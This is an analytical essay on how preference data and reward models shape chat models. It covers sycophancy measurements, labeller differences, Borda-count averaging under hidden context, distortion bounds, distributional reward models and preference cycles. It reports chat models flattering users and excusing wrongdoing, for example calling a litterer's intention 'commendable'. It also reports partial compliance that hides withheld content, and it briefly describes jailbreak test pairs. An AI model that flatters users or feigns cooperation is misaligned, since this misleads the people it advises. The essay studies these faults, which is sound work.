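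Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to advice, where there is often no fact for the user to be wrong about. Its framework, ELEPHANT, measures how far a reply protects the user's self-image. Eight chat models offered emotional validation in 76% of their replies to personal questions, compared with 22% of people's replies. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. On average, the models cleared 42% of the posters whom forum users had judged to be in the wrong. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. Forum users replied that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

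Those results concern chat models. To find out whether preference labels favour such behaviour, Cheng and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 personal-advice prompts from three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing or stopped short of suggesting real action. So the labels favoured a gentler tone, but not clearly more indulgent advice. The prompts had no community verdicts, however, so the comparison could not show whether labellers liked replies that excused bad behaviour.

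The role may call for a gentler manner. In an experiment reported in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies to sound more receptive without changing their conclusions. The rewritten replies scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy. By those measures, a friend who tells Sam the truth kindly may look more sycophantic than one who tells it coldly.

The forum's verdicts are also an imperfect standard. They come from strangers, and Cheng and colleagues caution that these may not represent how people advise those close to them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which uses similar material, adds that its human answers probably reflect American norms. A model that disagrees with the forum is departing from one community's norms for advice between strangers.

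It is also unclear how much of the flattery in chat models comes from preference labels. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. Before preference training, models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. On the ELEPHANT tests, the sycophancy score of one model, Tülu 3, rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 73.7% after preference training. Across three benchmarks and three families, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

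A flattering chatbot is therefore weak evidence that labellers rewarded flattery. But in all three families, the chosen replies leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, as measured by the models' internal representation of it. Many of the example answers also came from commercial models that had already had preference training, so earlier labels may have contributed to the flattery.

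### Guideline labels and users' votes

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, come closest to the test that the Sam example suggests, because they separate deserved agreement from undeserved. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to rate how far each reply agreed with it. In a check on 299 examples, its verdicts matched those of a majority of human raters 92% of the time. They then applied it to three datasets that differ in who does the choosing:

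- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, has crowdworkers pick the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves.
- Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who are using the site to compare models.
- Community Alignment has annotators in five countries compare four replies at a time, and its designers built it to study differences in values.

The figures below show how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

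| Prompts | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a claim by the user | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

The preference for agreement is modest and partly justified, since people with valid claims should be told they are right. The most revealing row is the one for invalid moral claims, where Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement more strongly than they did for valid factual claims. HH-RLHF crowdworkers barely favoured it there, and Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred replies that agreed less. The datasets also diverged when the stakes were high. Compared with low-stakes claims, high-stakes claims roughly doubled the preference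 for agreement on Chatbot Arena but reduced it by three quarters in HH-RLHF.

We would expect this pattern if votes are closer to measuring satisfaction and commissioned labels are closer to applying a standard. A voter who asked whether it was right to humiliate Sam has much more to lose from an honest answer than a crowdworker who only imagines having asked. This difference in stakes might explain the result better than written guidance does, because the HH-RLHF instructions were loose and put labellers in the user's position.

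The datasets also differ in their prompts and replies. In Chatbot Arena, the two replies usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends on who is asked, which examples they see, and what kind of judgement they are asked to make. A cleaner test would show the same people the same pairs twice, asking once which reply they like and once which reply a good adviser would give.

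Thumbs-up data probably reflect individual satisfaction more than votes do. The person pressing the button asked the question, sees only one reply, and usually has no instructions about what the button means. A developer who mixes these clicks with guideline labels gets a score that partly measures satisfaction and partly measures adherence to the guidelines, and can't tell from the score how much of each it contains.

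### When users and reward models disagree about refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models' scores, rather than the labels used to train them, with what users like when a request might be harmful. Its queries look innocent, and each is paired with a benign and a malicious motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or planning to rework the jokes to offend particular groups. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each query: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance, and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information that nobody could act on, without mentioning that anything is being withheld.

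After being assigned motives, 480 people gave 3,840 ratings of replies ranging from full compliance to flat refusal. Participants liked full compliance best whatever their motive. Among the ways of refusing, they liked partial compliance best, and it reduced their positive impressions less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

Five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored the same five kinds of reply. Among the ways of refusing, partial compliance often scored lowest. When the prompt gave a malicious motive, most of the six switched from scoring compliance higher to scoring refusal higher on innocent-looking queries. A score that tracked the asker's satisfaction would not switch this way, because participants with malicious motives still preferred to get what they asked for.

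Zheng and colleagues regard the mismatch with users as a fault in the reward models. If reward should measure fit to a role, part of the mismatch looks like success, since a good assistant has duties to the people the jokes would offend. Even the low scores for partial compliance are defensible, because that style creates an illusion of cooperation, which is reasonable to penalize under a standard that includes honesty. But the reward models may simply have learned to give vague answers low scores, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

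Another reason for caution is that the participants were playing a part, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in it. The reward models also did not share one standard. On a second set of requests that sounded harmful, two of them ranked full compliance first regardless of the motive. Finally, developers deliberately write rules and collect labels about refusal, so a reward model could have learned when to refuse without learning when to be tactful.

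### Whether a bad standard is still a standard

A defender of the role reading can accept all the evidence of flattery and argue that it shows labellers applying a bad standard. If labellers think a good assistant should be soothing, soothing replies score well because they fit that idea of the role. The idea is mistaken, but it is still a shared standard rather than one person's utility.

The reply is right that "individual utility" is the wrong label. A reward model trained on thousands of people's choices does not represent any one of them, and even a crowd with poor judgement can apply norms. The reply also helps identify the fault, so if the standard is bad, the developer should rewrite the guidance or choose different labellers. A better theory of the user's preferences would not help.

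But the reply explains little if it applies to any data, and any set of votes could be described as conforming to some standard, even "please whoever is asking". A score trained on that standard would match a measure of satisfaction exactly. The role reading is informative about a reward model only if the standard can conflict with what the asker wants. DeepMind's rule on financial advice meets this condition, as do the reward models that refused people with malicious motives. The Community Alignment labels meet it narrowly. The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims do not, and a policy would learn the same thing from them whether or not they are called a standard.

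A genuine standard can still be unfair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most labellers fail to notice certain kinds of discrimination, models trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected, who tend to know more about the harm. Coyne worries that a developer that presents its own policy as the public's judgement can appear to pass on responsibility that it still holds. The InstructGPT researchers said openly that the preferences were their own, so the reward model learned the role of an assistant as OpenAI conceived it.

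## The case that pairwise training averages away unstated context

Even a labeller with a sensible standard has to decide what situation it applies to. If the prompt asks what to say about Sam's weak draft without mentioning who is asking, one labeller may picture Sam's editor and another a friend. They pick different replies, and both labels enter the training data attached to the same prompt. The reward model has to give each reply a single score, and critics argue that this score averages over distinctions the labellers made.

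Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. It may be a fact about the asker, the labeller's own background, the instruction the labeller was following, or a momentary slip. They represent it by a variable z and write u(y, z) for how good reply y is when the hidden context is z. For a fixed prompt, the labels then reveal only how often each reply wins once all the contexts are mixed together:

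$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \Pr_z\big[u(y,z) > u(y',z)\big]$$

A tie counts as half a win. Like r(x, y), u can stand for satisfaction or for how well a reply meets the norms of role z, so the argument applies to shared standards as much as to personal taste.

### Training as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, meaning each reply's average rate of winning against the others. Suppose that the labels for the prompt about Sam split as follows:

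| Who the labeller pictures asking | Share of labels | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's editor | 40% | Blunt | Hedged | Tactful |
| Sam's friend | 40% | Tactful | Hedged | Blunt |
| A stranger | 20% | Hedged | Blunt | Tactful |

Labellers prefer the hedged reply to the blunt one when they picture a friend or a stranger, which is 60% of the time. They prefer it to the tactful one when they picture an editor or a stranger, which is also 60% of the time. They prefer the blunt reply to the tactful one 60% of the time too. The average win rates are therefore 0.6 for hedged, 0.5 for blunt and 0.4 for tactful. The hedged reply gets the highest score, although it is best in only 20% of cases. The overall order matches the ranking labellers give when they picture a stranger, which is the least common case.

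The proof is short. Training lowers the loss until no small change to any score would lower it further. For the score of a reply y, that point comes when

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \text{ beats } y')$$

The left side sums the model's predicted win rates for y, and the right side sums the actual win rates. Training therefore makes each reply's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate. Because σ is an increasing function, a reply with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent. So the reply with the higher score also has the higher average actual win rate.

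For Sam's draft, the scores that satisfy this condition are about 0.27 for hedged, 0 for blunt and −0.27 for tactful. They predict that hedged beats blunt 57% of the time and beats tactful 63% of the time. The true rate is 60% in both cases, which is the average of the two predictions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to alignment, traces this equation back to Zermelo's work on tournaments.

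The theorem assumes unlimited data, scores that can be set independently for each reply, and comparisons that cover the candidate replies evenly. Real training violates all three assumptions, usually in ways that don't help recover the hidden context. A reward model scores every reply with one network, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear head on fixed hidden states can, in some cases, score a reply above a rival that every labeller ranked higher, which Borda count would never do.

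Uneven coverage matters because language models often produce several versions of the same answer. If the candidates include three wordings of the tactful reply instead of one, the blunt reply's average win rate rises from 0.5 to 0.55, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Developers also often replace a split vote with the majority's choice before training. The rule then ranks replies by how many rivals each one beats by majority. The hedged reply beats both of the others and the tactful reply beats neither, so the order stays the same, but the training data no longer reflects the 40% of labels that put tact first.

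Borda count is defensible because it favours widely acceptable replies over replies that some people love and others hate. In the example, nobody ranks the hedged reply last, and hedging may be wise if an adviser can't tell who is asking. Halpern and colleagues add the classic objection that favouring widely acceptable replies rewards blandness.

### What happens to the stakes

A comparison records which reply is better but not how much better. Suppose that friends have much more to lose, because a harsh verdict could end the friendship. Give the best, middle and worst replies values of 10, 2 and 0 for friends, and 2, 1 and 0 for everyone else. The average values are:

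- tactful: 0.4 × 10 = 4.0
- hedged: 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.6
- blunt: 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0

The tactful reply is now the best on average by a wide margin. But nobody's ranking has changed, so the labels are the same and the hedged reply still gets the highest score. Borda count in effect replaces each value with its rank within the group, so a friend's 10 counts the same as an editor's 2.

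Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. A minority needs that information badly, but pairwise training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

Even a better algorithm can't recover the size of people's gains and losses from such data. Suppose half of the labellers would gain 3 from switching to a new reply and the other half would lose 1. In another population, half would gain 1 and half would lose 3. Switching raises average utility in the first population and lowers it in the second, but both produce an even split of labels. The researchers also prove that the ranking matches average utility if hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every reply. Careless clicking might meet that condition, but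 a norm that favours tact for friends and frankness for editors doesn't, because it raises the value of some replies and lowers the value of others.

So far, labellers have always chosen the reply they think better. People are less consistent than that, and their inconsistency carries some information about stakes, since someone with little at stake picks the worse reply more often. Suppose instead that each labeller follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own, with β measuring how consistently they choose. At β = 1, a labeller picks a reply that is better by one point 73% of the time, and at β = 0.5 they do so 62% of the time. The average win rates then become:

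| Consistency of labellers | Tactful | Hedged | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the better reply | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

With the noisiest labellers, training picks the tactful reply after all. It does worst with labellers who never make a mistake.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) turned this into a general theory. They describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical" user, and ask how much real users lose when a policy serves that user instead. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, for the worst-case population. For Sam's draft with perfectly consistent labellers, the ratio is 4.0/1.6, or 2.5.

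They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2 when β is large. Borda count does worse, with a distortion of at least about β and at most on the order of β². Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. Without scoring replies, it trains a policy that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. With β = 1 in the example, the tactful reply wins 53% of comparisons with the hedged one and just over 50% with the blunt one, so Nash learning would choose it, while Borda count chooses the hedged reply. With perfectly consistent labellers, though, Nash learning would also choose the hedged reply, because a better voting rule helps only if the labels still reflect how much is at stake.

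Gölz and colleagues also found that the loss from RLHF can grow exponentially with β once training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a later paper with one author in common, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this growth to a mismatch between the replies labellers compared and the replies the starting model tends to write. When the two match, RLHF with a cap on rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. They conclude that diverse preferences alone don't usually break RLHF. That seems fair about catastrophic losses, but even the best possible guarantee gets worse as β grows.

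These results show that the tactful reply is better on average only if a friend's lost friendship and an editor's wasted afternoon can be measured on the same scale and added together. A critic of context-free utility who thinks norms don't work this way can still object that the hedged reply breaks both the editor's norm and the friend's, but can't cite the figure of 4.0 as evidence.

### What the prompt can reveal

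The main reply is that the theorem applies to one prompt at a time. If the prompt says that the asker is Sam's editor, labellers will all picture an editor, and the Borda ranking for that prompt will be the editors' ranking. A prompt that mentions a friend has a separate ranking. Bradley-Terry training doesn't require the two rankings to agree, so it averages only over context that the prompt leaves out.

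Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) formalise this reply in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their method learns a policy that can respond differently to different groups of users, such as age groups, even when the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the loss for that group shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. But if the visible information about users is unrelated to their preferences, the worst-case loss is as bad as before.

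They tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For whichever group fared worst, distortion was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, and 1.12 when a coffee was chosen at random. Training on everyone's pooled preferences therefore left the worst-served group worse off than choosing at random. The researchers picked the groups after looking at some of the data, and coffee is a matter of taste, so the test only illustrates how the theory might apply to social roles.

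A prompt can also reveal a role without naming it. "We've been close since school" suggests a friend, and "the proofs are due on Monday" suggests an editor. These hints can help a reward model even when the role remains uncertain. If the wording leads 80% of labellers to picture a friend, the tactful reply beats each of the others 80% of the time and gets the highest score. Base models should be good at picking up such hints.

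An appendix to the paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues contains some of the best evidence for this reply. They wanted to study hidden context in HH-RLHF, where some labels record which response is more helpful and others which is more harmless. The reward model's input doesn't include which question the labeller answered, but the models could infer it from the prompt. Most prompts in the harmlessness portion were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the reward models learned to recognise them and judge the responses by harmlessness. To make the context hidden, the researchers had to relabel a random half of the data with the opposite question in mind.

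However, the separation in that dataset was unusually clear. "Sam's second half doesn't work. What should I say?" could equally well come from an editor, a friend or a stranger. Even perfect inference could recover only the 40/40/20 split, so the theorem applies in full. A larger base model or more data wouldn't help, because the text contains no information about which of them is asking.

Labellers usually read the same text as the reward model, so in such cases they aren't told the role either. Each assumes one, perhaps drawing on their own life, so the 40/40/20 split may reflect who the labellers are more than who asks for advice. Users who vote on replies to their own questions do know the role, but the reward model learns only which reply they preferred.

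Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often labellers disagree and why. They studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies to open-ended requests, mostly from real users. After setting aside pairs on which people had at most a slight preference, they found conflicting choices in 39% of one dataset and 24% of the other. In samples of these disagreements that they examined by hand, an underspecified request contributed to 20% of cases in the first dataset and 22% in the second, differing tastes in length to 38% and 44%, and mistakes in the replies to 14% and 24%. Missing information about the task is therefore a common source of disagreement but not the main one, though someone's taste in length may also depend on a situation that the prompt leaves out.

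They also found that reward models scored disputed pairs almost as decisively as agreed ones. In one model, trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5, the average gap between two replies' scores was 1.57 where labellers agreed on a winner and 1.34 where they strongly disagreed. Where most labellers called a tie, it was 0.86. This is worse than the Borda theorem implies, because an ideal Bradley-Terry model would at least give a 60/40 split a small gap. Training on every labeller's choice instead of the majority's didn't fix the problem.

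A policy could handle an ambiguous prompt by asking how the person knows Sam. But Zhang and colleagues found that model judges tend to give lower scores to replies that ask for clarification, even when people disagree about which reply is better.

### Whose views come out

If training averages over people, the result will depend on whose labels were used and how the model generalises from them. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with US survey respondents. The survey had 493 questions on topics such as science, politics and personal relationships, with results for 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these were to each group's answers.

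The reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

These results show that a reward model's opinions aren't a neutral average of the public's, but they can't show that Borda-style averaging is the cause. The models might share training data, or their base models might share a slant. The method may also give too good a score to a model that can barely tell the answers apart. Such a model's percentages would be nearly even, which could put it fairly close to any group whose members disagree among themselves.

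Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a demographic description to the prompt. One version was a short biography, another was an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and the third showed the person answering a survey question about themselves. The effect sizes were tiny, between 0.064 and 0.148, and most models matched a group better without the steering. This is a problem for the main reply, which depends on reward models responding to such context. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that explicit instructions didn't reliably make a very small reward model use a person's earlier choices.

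But most of the seven models were small or dated even when Elle tested them, mainly in 2024. Being female or earning under $30,000 makes some opinions a little more likely, but unlike a role such as editor, it doesn't prescribe how to advise Sam. A model that responded strongly to it would therefore be stereotyping.

### Scoring with a range instead of a number

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial repair, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores. In the simpler version, the head has two outputs, a mean μ and a spread s. When a labeller picks y over y′, the loss is

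$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(y')^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability, so the fraction inside it determines the predicted chance that y wins. If labellers disagree about a reply in ways the text doesn't explain, the model can lower its loss by widening the spread. A second version divides the scale into ten possible scores and learns a probability for each. In both versions, the spread is meant to represent disagreement between contexts, which more data of the same kind wouldn't remove.

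They tested this on the relabelled HH-RLHF data, with reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They also collected 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One reply in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful reply, and how often it agreed with people about which reply to an ordinary request was more helpful:

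| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, mixed labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-score version, mixed labels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score version, mixed labels, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the value at the bottom 1% of a reply's range of scores. A harmful but useful answer does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its range is wide and its cautious score is low even though its average is high. Using the average alone didn't help. The model could also detect the mixture of labels without being given that information. The text explained 0.63 of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 0.53 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.41 for the two together.

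The test shows that the method can find hidden context that researchers deliberately added. GPT-3.5 supplied the new labels, which matched the original labeller's only 63% of the time when both answered the same question, so some of the spread must come from ordinary noise.

Cautious scoring also suits jailbreaks better than tact. For Sam's draft, the blunt and tactful replies would both have wide ranges of scores, since each is best for one large group and worst for another. The hedged reply is never worst, so a cautious score would favour it even more strongly than Borda count does. A wide range would be more useful as a sign that more information is needed. Zhang and colleagues trained their own distributional reward models for this purpose and found them better than standard ones at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

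Other repairs try to separate the groups instead of measuring how far apart they are. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several Bradley-Terry models and weights each one according to the prompt. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per labeller are enough to identify the types of people in the population and their proportions, but one is not. With one label each, nobody can tell whether the people who prefer tactful responses to hedged ones are the same people who prefer hedged responses to blunt ones. A second label from each person would begin to reveal that friends form a group with its own consistent ranking. The policy would still need some way to identify when a user belongs to that group.

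## The case that a single number cannot hold norms

Writing the asker's role into the prompt would remove much of the averaging, but some objections to scalar scores would remain. Even if the reward model and every labeller read a full account of who is asking, how Sam takes criticism and what Sam's writing group expects, critics could still object that some norms depend on what other options a person has, that someone can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that some values can't be compared. They could also point out that comparing replies to one prompt doesn't determine how the scores for that prompt relate to the scores for another.

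### Norms that depend on the alternatives

The economist Amartya Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking beyond the choices, for instance to the values or norms behind them. In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two.

Suppose a guest takes nothing when there is one apple but takes an apple when there are two. No fixed pair of scores for "take an apple" and "take nothing" fits both choices, because the first requires "take nothing" to score higher and the second requires "take an apple" to score higher. The guest also violates Luce's axiom, since adding a second apple changes the odds between taking the first apple and taking nothing.

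Pairwise data can hide the norm completely. Suppose labellers judge each pair as if its two options were the only ones available. Taking nothing then beats taking either apple, because that apple would be the last one, and the two apples tie with each other. The average win rates are 1 for taking nothing and 0.25 for each apple, so Bradley-Terry training ranks taking nothing first. A guest who followed those scores would take nothing even when the basket held two apples.

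The obvious fix is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" can then be separate outcomes with separate scores. For a reward model, this means stating in the prompt how many apples there are. Some philosophers and economists object that if any difference can go into the description, no pattern of choice will count as inconsistent. That is a fair objection to utility as a theory of rationality, but it doesn't apply to a reward model, which only has to give the right scores.

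*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) offers a more disciplined repair. It keeps the simple descriptions of the options and represents a norm as a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that nobody may choose from it. The person then picks the best permitted option according to a single ranking. Sen's guest always prefers an apple to nothing, but the norm forbids the apple when the menu is one apple or nothing. This keeps a single ranking by moving the norm outside it, which arguably concedes Sen's point. A reward model built this way would need a separate rule that takes the whole menu as input.

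Sen also described menus that carry information. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the host. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) added that preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. A guest who would never reach for the last apple may happily accept it from the host. A prompt can state both what the options were and how the choice came about.

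In ordinary chat, the menu of possible replies hardly varies. Halpern and colleagues note that it is effectively unbounded, so a policy advising on Sam's draft could write almost anything, whichever two replies a labeller compared. Choosing the blunt reply is therefore never like taking the last apple. Menus do vary when the options are limited. For example, ticking "not ready" on a draft that needs small changes is mild if the writing group's feedback form offers only "ready" and "not ready", but harsh if the form also offers "nearly ready". An agent that books seats or spends a shared budget will meet such cases often, but a developer can put the available options in the prompt, such as the boxes on the form or the number of seats left.

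Labels are harder to repair when they depended on which two replies were compared, as when the blunt reply seemed measured only next to a savage one. So Sen's examples rule out scores that ignore the alternatives, but not a scalar score from a model whose input describes those alternatives.

### Preferences that run in circles

Suppose everyone knows the asker is Sam's friend, but labellers disagree about what friends owe each other. One third of them value frankness most and rank the replies blunt, hedged, tactful. Another third value modesty and rank them hedged, tactful, blunt. The rest value kindness but despise hedging, so they rank them tactful, blunt, hedged. Each labeller is consistent, yet two thirds prefer blunt to hedged, two thirds prefer hedged to tactful, and two thirds prefer tactful to blunt.

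Each reply wins half of its comparisons overall, so Bradley-Terry training gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Labellers with no preference at all would produce the same scores.

How often majorities form such cycles depends on how much people agree. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three labellers each rank n replies at random, the chance of a cycle is at least

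$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for constants c₁ and c₂, so a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows. The paper proves a bound of the same form when some replies are more popular than others. But a cycle somewhere among hundreds of replies does little harm if one reply beats all the rest.

Some of the direct evidence comes from model judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more cycles than GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles generally became more common as the competing models got closer in quality, which looks more like difficulty telling replies apart than a circular norm.

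*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation: a model may switch between several coherent rankings, and its preferences look circular only when its answers are pooled. Several scalar scores, one for each ranking, would then describe the model better than a single circular preference. The example of Sam's friend has the same structure. No labeller there holds a circular view of friendship, so the cycle comes from taking the majority of their answers, not from any norm. A developer still has to decide how to combine the labellers' views, and a single scalar score hides that decision.

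A general preference model can represent the cycle. It gives each reply a list of numbers v(y) instead of one score, and compares two replies with the formula

$$s(y,y') = v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y'), \qquad W^{\top} = -W$$

The chance that y beats y′ is σ(s). The condition on W means that swapping the replies flips the sign of s, so the two chances add up to 1. With two numbers per reply, each reply can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface, and s is the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Suppose all three arrows have length 1, with blunt at 0°, hedged at 120° and tactful at 240°. The sine of 120° is about 0.87, so blunt beats hedged, hedged beats tactful, and tactful beats blunt, each 70% of the time.

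*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposed this design for language models and showed that it can learn preference cycles that researchers constructed from UltraFeedback. A scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right.

The flat surface has its own limitation. Suppose that somebody writes a fourth reply that most labellers prefer to each of the other three. Its arrow would have to be less than half a turn behind each of the others, which is impossible when they are spread evenly around the circle. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that more dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of them some cycle leaves no room for a clear winner. Their hybrid model therefore adds back an ordinary reward:

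$$s(y,y') = r(y) - r(y') + v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y')$$

The difference in rewards handles the overall ranking, and the last term handles the circular remainder. They compared the three designs on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick good replies over worse ones. The table gives average accuracy for the best version of each design:

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
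| Scalar reward | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The gains are small, and it isn't clear that cycles explain them. Removing parts of the hybrid sometimes raised its accuracy, by up to 0.58 points on the larger model. Huang and colleagues also found that the term meant to capture cycles probably captured some of the ordinary ranking. A benchmark with known right answers contains little disagreement about norms, so it can't show how much the extra term would help with advice about Sam.

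For the three-way split over Sam's draft, Nash learning would produce a policy that gives each reply a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the mixture reflects a disagreement that a single ranking would hide. But it is an odd account of norms, because two friends of Sam could ask the same question and get opposite advice by chance, even though each labeller thinks there is a right answer.

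Practical versions also return to scalar scores. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements Direct Nash Optimization, which in theory rewards a reply for how often it beats the policy's other replies. Computing that exactly is impractical, so a judge such as GPT-4o rates each reply against written criteria. The method then uses DPO's loss to train on pairs whose ratings are far apart. Because each reply gets one rating, the resulting preferences between replies to a prompt can't form a cycle.

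The method still raised both models' win rates against GPT-4o over three rounds. After adjusting for length, Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 31.7% to 45.3% and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. But GPT-4o also supplied example replies, rated the candidates and judged the final test, and each result comes from a single run. The improvement is stronger evidence for repeatedly collecting new comparisons from the current policy than for representing cycles.

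Huang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training Gemma 2 9B with a scalar preference model and, separately, with their full method, which combines the hybrid model with a new training schedule. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat replies, the starting model won 38.4% of comparisons, the scalar version 48.8% and the full method 52.2%. The scalar version therefore achieved about three quarters of the full method's improvement.

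*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard iterative Nash learning can need exponentially more data as the penalty for drifting gets weaker, because the policy explores too little. The paper also proposes a fix. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) considers Stackelberg games, in which one player moves first and the other responds. In an earlier method of this kind, the second player learns to write a better reply after seeing the first player's.

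### Values that do not compare

In the circular example, every labeller could rank the replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people sometimes can't rank options that are good or bad in very different ways. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without finding the two equally good, which the researchers call a preferential gap.

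A scalar can give two options the same score, but equally good options behave differently from options that can't be compared. Suppose labellers split evenly between the blunt and tactful replies to Sam's friend. Someone then corrects a clumsy sentence in the tactful reply, and 90% of labellers prefer the corrected version to the original. If the two original replies were equally good, labellers should now favour the corrected reply over the blunt one. If honesty and kindness can't be compared here, labellers may still split evenly despite the correction.

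Bradley-Terry scores can't fit that second pattern. A 90% preference needs a score gap of about 2.2 and an even split needs a gap of 0, so fitting two of the three comparisons makes the third wrong. Training on equal numbers of all three produces a compromise, in which the model predicts that the corrected reply beats the original 76% of the time and the blunt one 64% of the time. The 64% prediction turns a difference in style into a preference for kindness.

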